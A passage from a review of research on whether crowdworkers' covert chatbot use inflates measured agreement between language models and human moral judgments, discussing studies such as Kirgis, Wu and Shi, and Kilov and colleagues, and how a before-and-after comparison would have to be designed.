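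The instructions could also have raised the models' scores, even if nobody pasted in a model's labels. Nakamura and colleagues wrote them from the original articles with help from GPT-5.5 and then checked them, and instructions drafted by a model might suit other models. When the researchers repeated the analysis for three papers that had their own detailed codebooks, the main findings held.

They also recruited 165 workers through CloudResearch Connect, disabled copying and pasting, and added checks for bots. These workers agreed with the three coders less than the models did. If most of them had used a current chatbot to choose their labels, they should have agreed with the coders about as well as the models did. Widespread chatbot use is therefore unlikely, though a few workers may have used one.

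The result shows that a model can exceed the human ceiling when the reference data almost certainly contain no model-generated answers. It concerns topics such as taxes, gun control and negative campaigning, so it can't settle how well models match people's moral opinions.

### Where models still differ from people

Some comparisons mainly find disagreement. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) asked 21 models to rate how wrong the acts in 116 vignettes were. The vignettes draw on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The human ratings came from a nationally representative American sample in a 2015 paper by Scott Clifford and others, so they too predate ChatGPT.

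Models ranked the types of violation roughly as people did, but on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious. The largest gap was on loyalty, which fits GPT-3.5's leniency towards disloyal coaches. For almost every developer, the ratings from larger and more capable models were further from the human ratings.

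Clifford's paper is also one of the five behind the 0.95 correlation, so comparisons with the same source of human data can show both a high correlation and systematic gaps. The trend with model size is some evidence against models reciting published ratings. Larger models usually retain more of their training text, so if recall were driving their answers, they should have moved closer to Clifford's numbers. Post-training could have pushed them away again, and Kirgis could not test where the differences came from.

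Human answers collected before ChatGPT by the Moral Machine, a website where people chose whom a driverless car should spare, give a similar picture. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares how strongly each feature of the potential victims affected the choices of models and people. GPT-4 models mostly favoured sparing the same kinds of people and animals as humans did, but more strongly. Their preference for saving humans over animals was above 0.9, compared with 0.6 for people, and their preference for saving people who obey the law was 0.6, compared with 0.3. However, they slightly favoured overweight people over fit ones, while humans favoured fit people.

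Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, compared how language models and people judge the motives behind an act. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place, and either stays silent or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Two samples, of 125 and 742 people, had rated the doctor's motives on a six-point scale in an earlier project. When the doctor reported the fraud, four Claude models rated him as more concerned for others than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points, and as less eager to harm his colleague, by 0.08 to 1.71 points.

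The difference was clearer when people answered in their own words. In a parallel scenario, 201 participants explained why an employee had kept quiet or reported colleagues. Depending on the version, between 8.5% and 16.3% of them mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, gave such a motive in at most 1% of its answers. This rose to between 55% and 93% when the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, so the model could attribute malice to the employee but rarely did so unprompted.

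Wu and Shi do not say when the earlier project collected its answers, so some participants may have had access to a chatbot. If they used one with this charitable tendency, the real difference is larger than the published one. On average across the four versions, about 11.5% of participants mentioned malice. If a tenth of the answers had come from a chatbot that never mentioned it, the true share among people would be nearly 13%. Similarly, a true gap of 1 point on the rating scale would appear as 0.9. Because pasted answers make real differences look smaller, they can't explain the differences that researchers still find.

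### The case for doing without a human baseline

Some researchers have begun to treat contamination as a reason to stop comparing models with people. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) list it alongside cost and slowness in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They write that 30% to 90% of online responses may be compromised, that contamination of 3% to 7% can be enough to distort results, and that model-mediated answers made up as many as 45% of submissions in one study.

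Most of the rates measured since are much lower, and some of these figures measure something other than model-generated answers. The 30% to 90% range covers "inauthentic or fraudulent" responses, which include those from people who lie to get paid. One of the two sources cited for that range is the Prolific study of abstract summaries, a task the researchers chose because it tempts people to use a chatbot. The 45% is the share of participants who tried to copy or paste on a single page.

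Sehgal and colleagues report that published estimates of AI assistance range from 0% to 35%, and they observed 1% across Prolific submissions of all kinds. Kilov and colleagues also describe the problem as growing, but the chat histories show no such trend. Only Mechanical Turk has produced rates near 35%.

The 3% to 7% comes from Westwood's calculation for close polls. If a tested model matches the chatbot 25 percentage points more often than it matches people, a *c* in that range raises its agreement score by about 0.008 to 0.018. An error that small could reverse a close ranking, but it would not make poor agreement look good.

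Kilov and colleagues propose comparing a model's answers with its own earlier answers. They generated 1,000 moral vignettes and asked eight models to list the morally relevant features of each. They then added material that should make no difference, such as an unrelated emotional story, irrelevant details or an old chat history, and asked again. The number of features listed often changed, but their meaning stayed similar enough to pass a preset threshold. This score uses no human labels, so workers who submit model-generated answers can't contaminate it.

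The method still depends indirectly on human data, because it assumes that models identify the right features in the undisturbed vignettes. The paper bases that assumption on earlier comparisons with people, including the one by Dillion and colleagues. Covert chatbot use can't have affected that comparison, but it may have affected newer ones.

A model can also give consistent ratings because it ignores morally important changes. GPT-4o mini's ratings of Schröder and colleagues' original and reworded scenarios correlated at 0.99, while people's correlated at 0.54. A high correlation doesn't show whether the changes a model ignored were important. A fuller test would include changes that ought to alter the answer, and someone would have to decide which changes those are.

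At a *c* of 1%, contamination is a reason to check where the labels came from, and perhaps to collect some under supervision, but not to stop using human labels. There are better reasons to look beyond human baselines. For example, Snoswell and colleagues are concerned that matching human judgments on carefully curated scenarios may not test the moral reasoning that models need in real use.

### What a before-and-after comparison would have to hold constant

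The obvious way to look for inflation in published work is to compare a model's agreement with human answers from before and after November 2022. Nobody seems to have designed such a comparison, and existing figures can't replace one. Versions of GPT-3.5 correlated with people at 0.95 on the 464 old ratings, 0.97 on the 30 scenarios that Prolific workers rated later, and 0.93 on 144 scenarios in the 2026 study by Dillion, Liu and others. Each figure comes from different items. The figures differ by more than a *c* of 10% would change a correlation this high, and the differences go in both directions.

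The items would therefore need identical wording, since changing one word moved some human averages by more than three points. But the tested model may have seen the old ratings of those items in training. If so, its agreement with them will be too high, and the rise that pasted answers cause in the new data will look too small. Using unpublished old ratings would avoid this. The tested model must also stay the same, because newer and larger models differ from people in different ways.

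The two groups of people must come from the same population. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares how 1,510 Americans on Prolific and 1,099 from panels run by Ipsos and other firms answered the same survey about the moral status of AI in November and December 2024. Their answers differed significantly on 82% of the items, even after weighting to match the census. For example, 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66% of the other sample.

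Contamination is an unlikely cause of that gap. Even if every pasted answer opposed the ban, *c* would have to be nearly 14% to lower support from 66% to 57%. The Prolific sample was more educated, more liberal and more familiar with AI, but these and the other measured differences explained little of the gap on most of the survey's main scales. A researcher who compared an old national sample with new Prolific data could easily mistake a difference like this for the effect of chatbots, and adjusting for age, income or politics might not remove the difference.

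People's opinions also change over time. In the nationally representative samples that Pauketat and colleagues describe, support for banning artificial sentience rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Opinions about theft or cruelty probably change more slowly than opinions about AI, but even a small shift could exceed the inflation expected at realistic values of *c*.

Chatbots may cause some of the shift by changing people's views. In the 2023 experiment reported in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ChatGPT's advice swayed readers' moral judgments. Where such changes last, any extra agreement they create with later models is genuine.

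To separate a change of opinion from pasted model answers, researchers would need three sets of answers: the old ones, new ones from workers at home, and new ones from similar workers under supervision. Suppose a model agrees with the old answers 60% of the time, the home answers 65%, and the supervised answers 63%. The three-point rise from the old answers to the supervised ones reflects changed opinions, along with any remaining differences between the samples. The two-point gap between the supervised and home answers is the best estimate of inflation. Supervision may also affect what people admit to thinking, especially about embarrassing subjects, so researchers would need to take some care with the questions.

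The groups would also have to be large. If a *c* of 10% raises a score of 0.65 by 0.025, each of the two new groups would need about 2,900 independent labels for that difference to be twice its standard error. At a *c* of 1%, each would need about 290,000.
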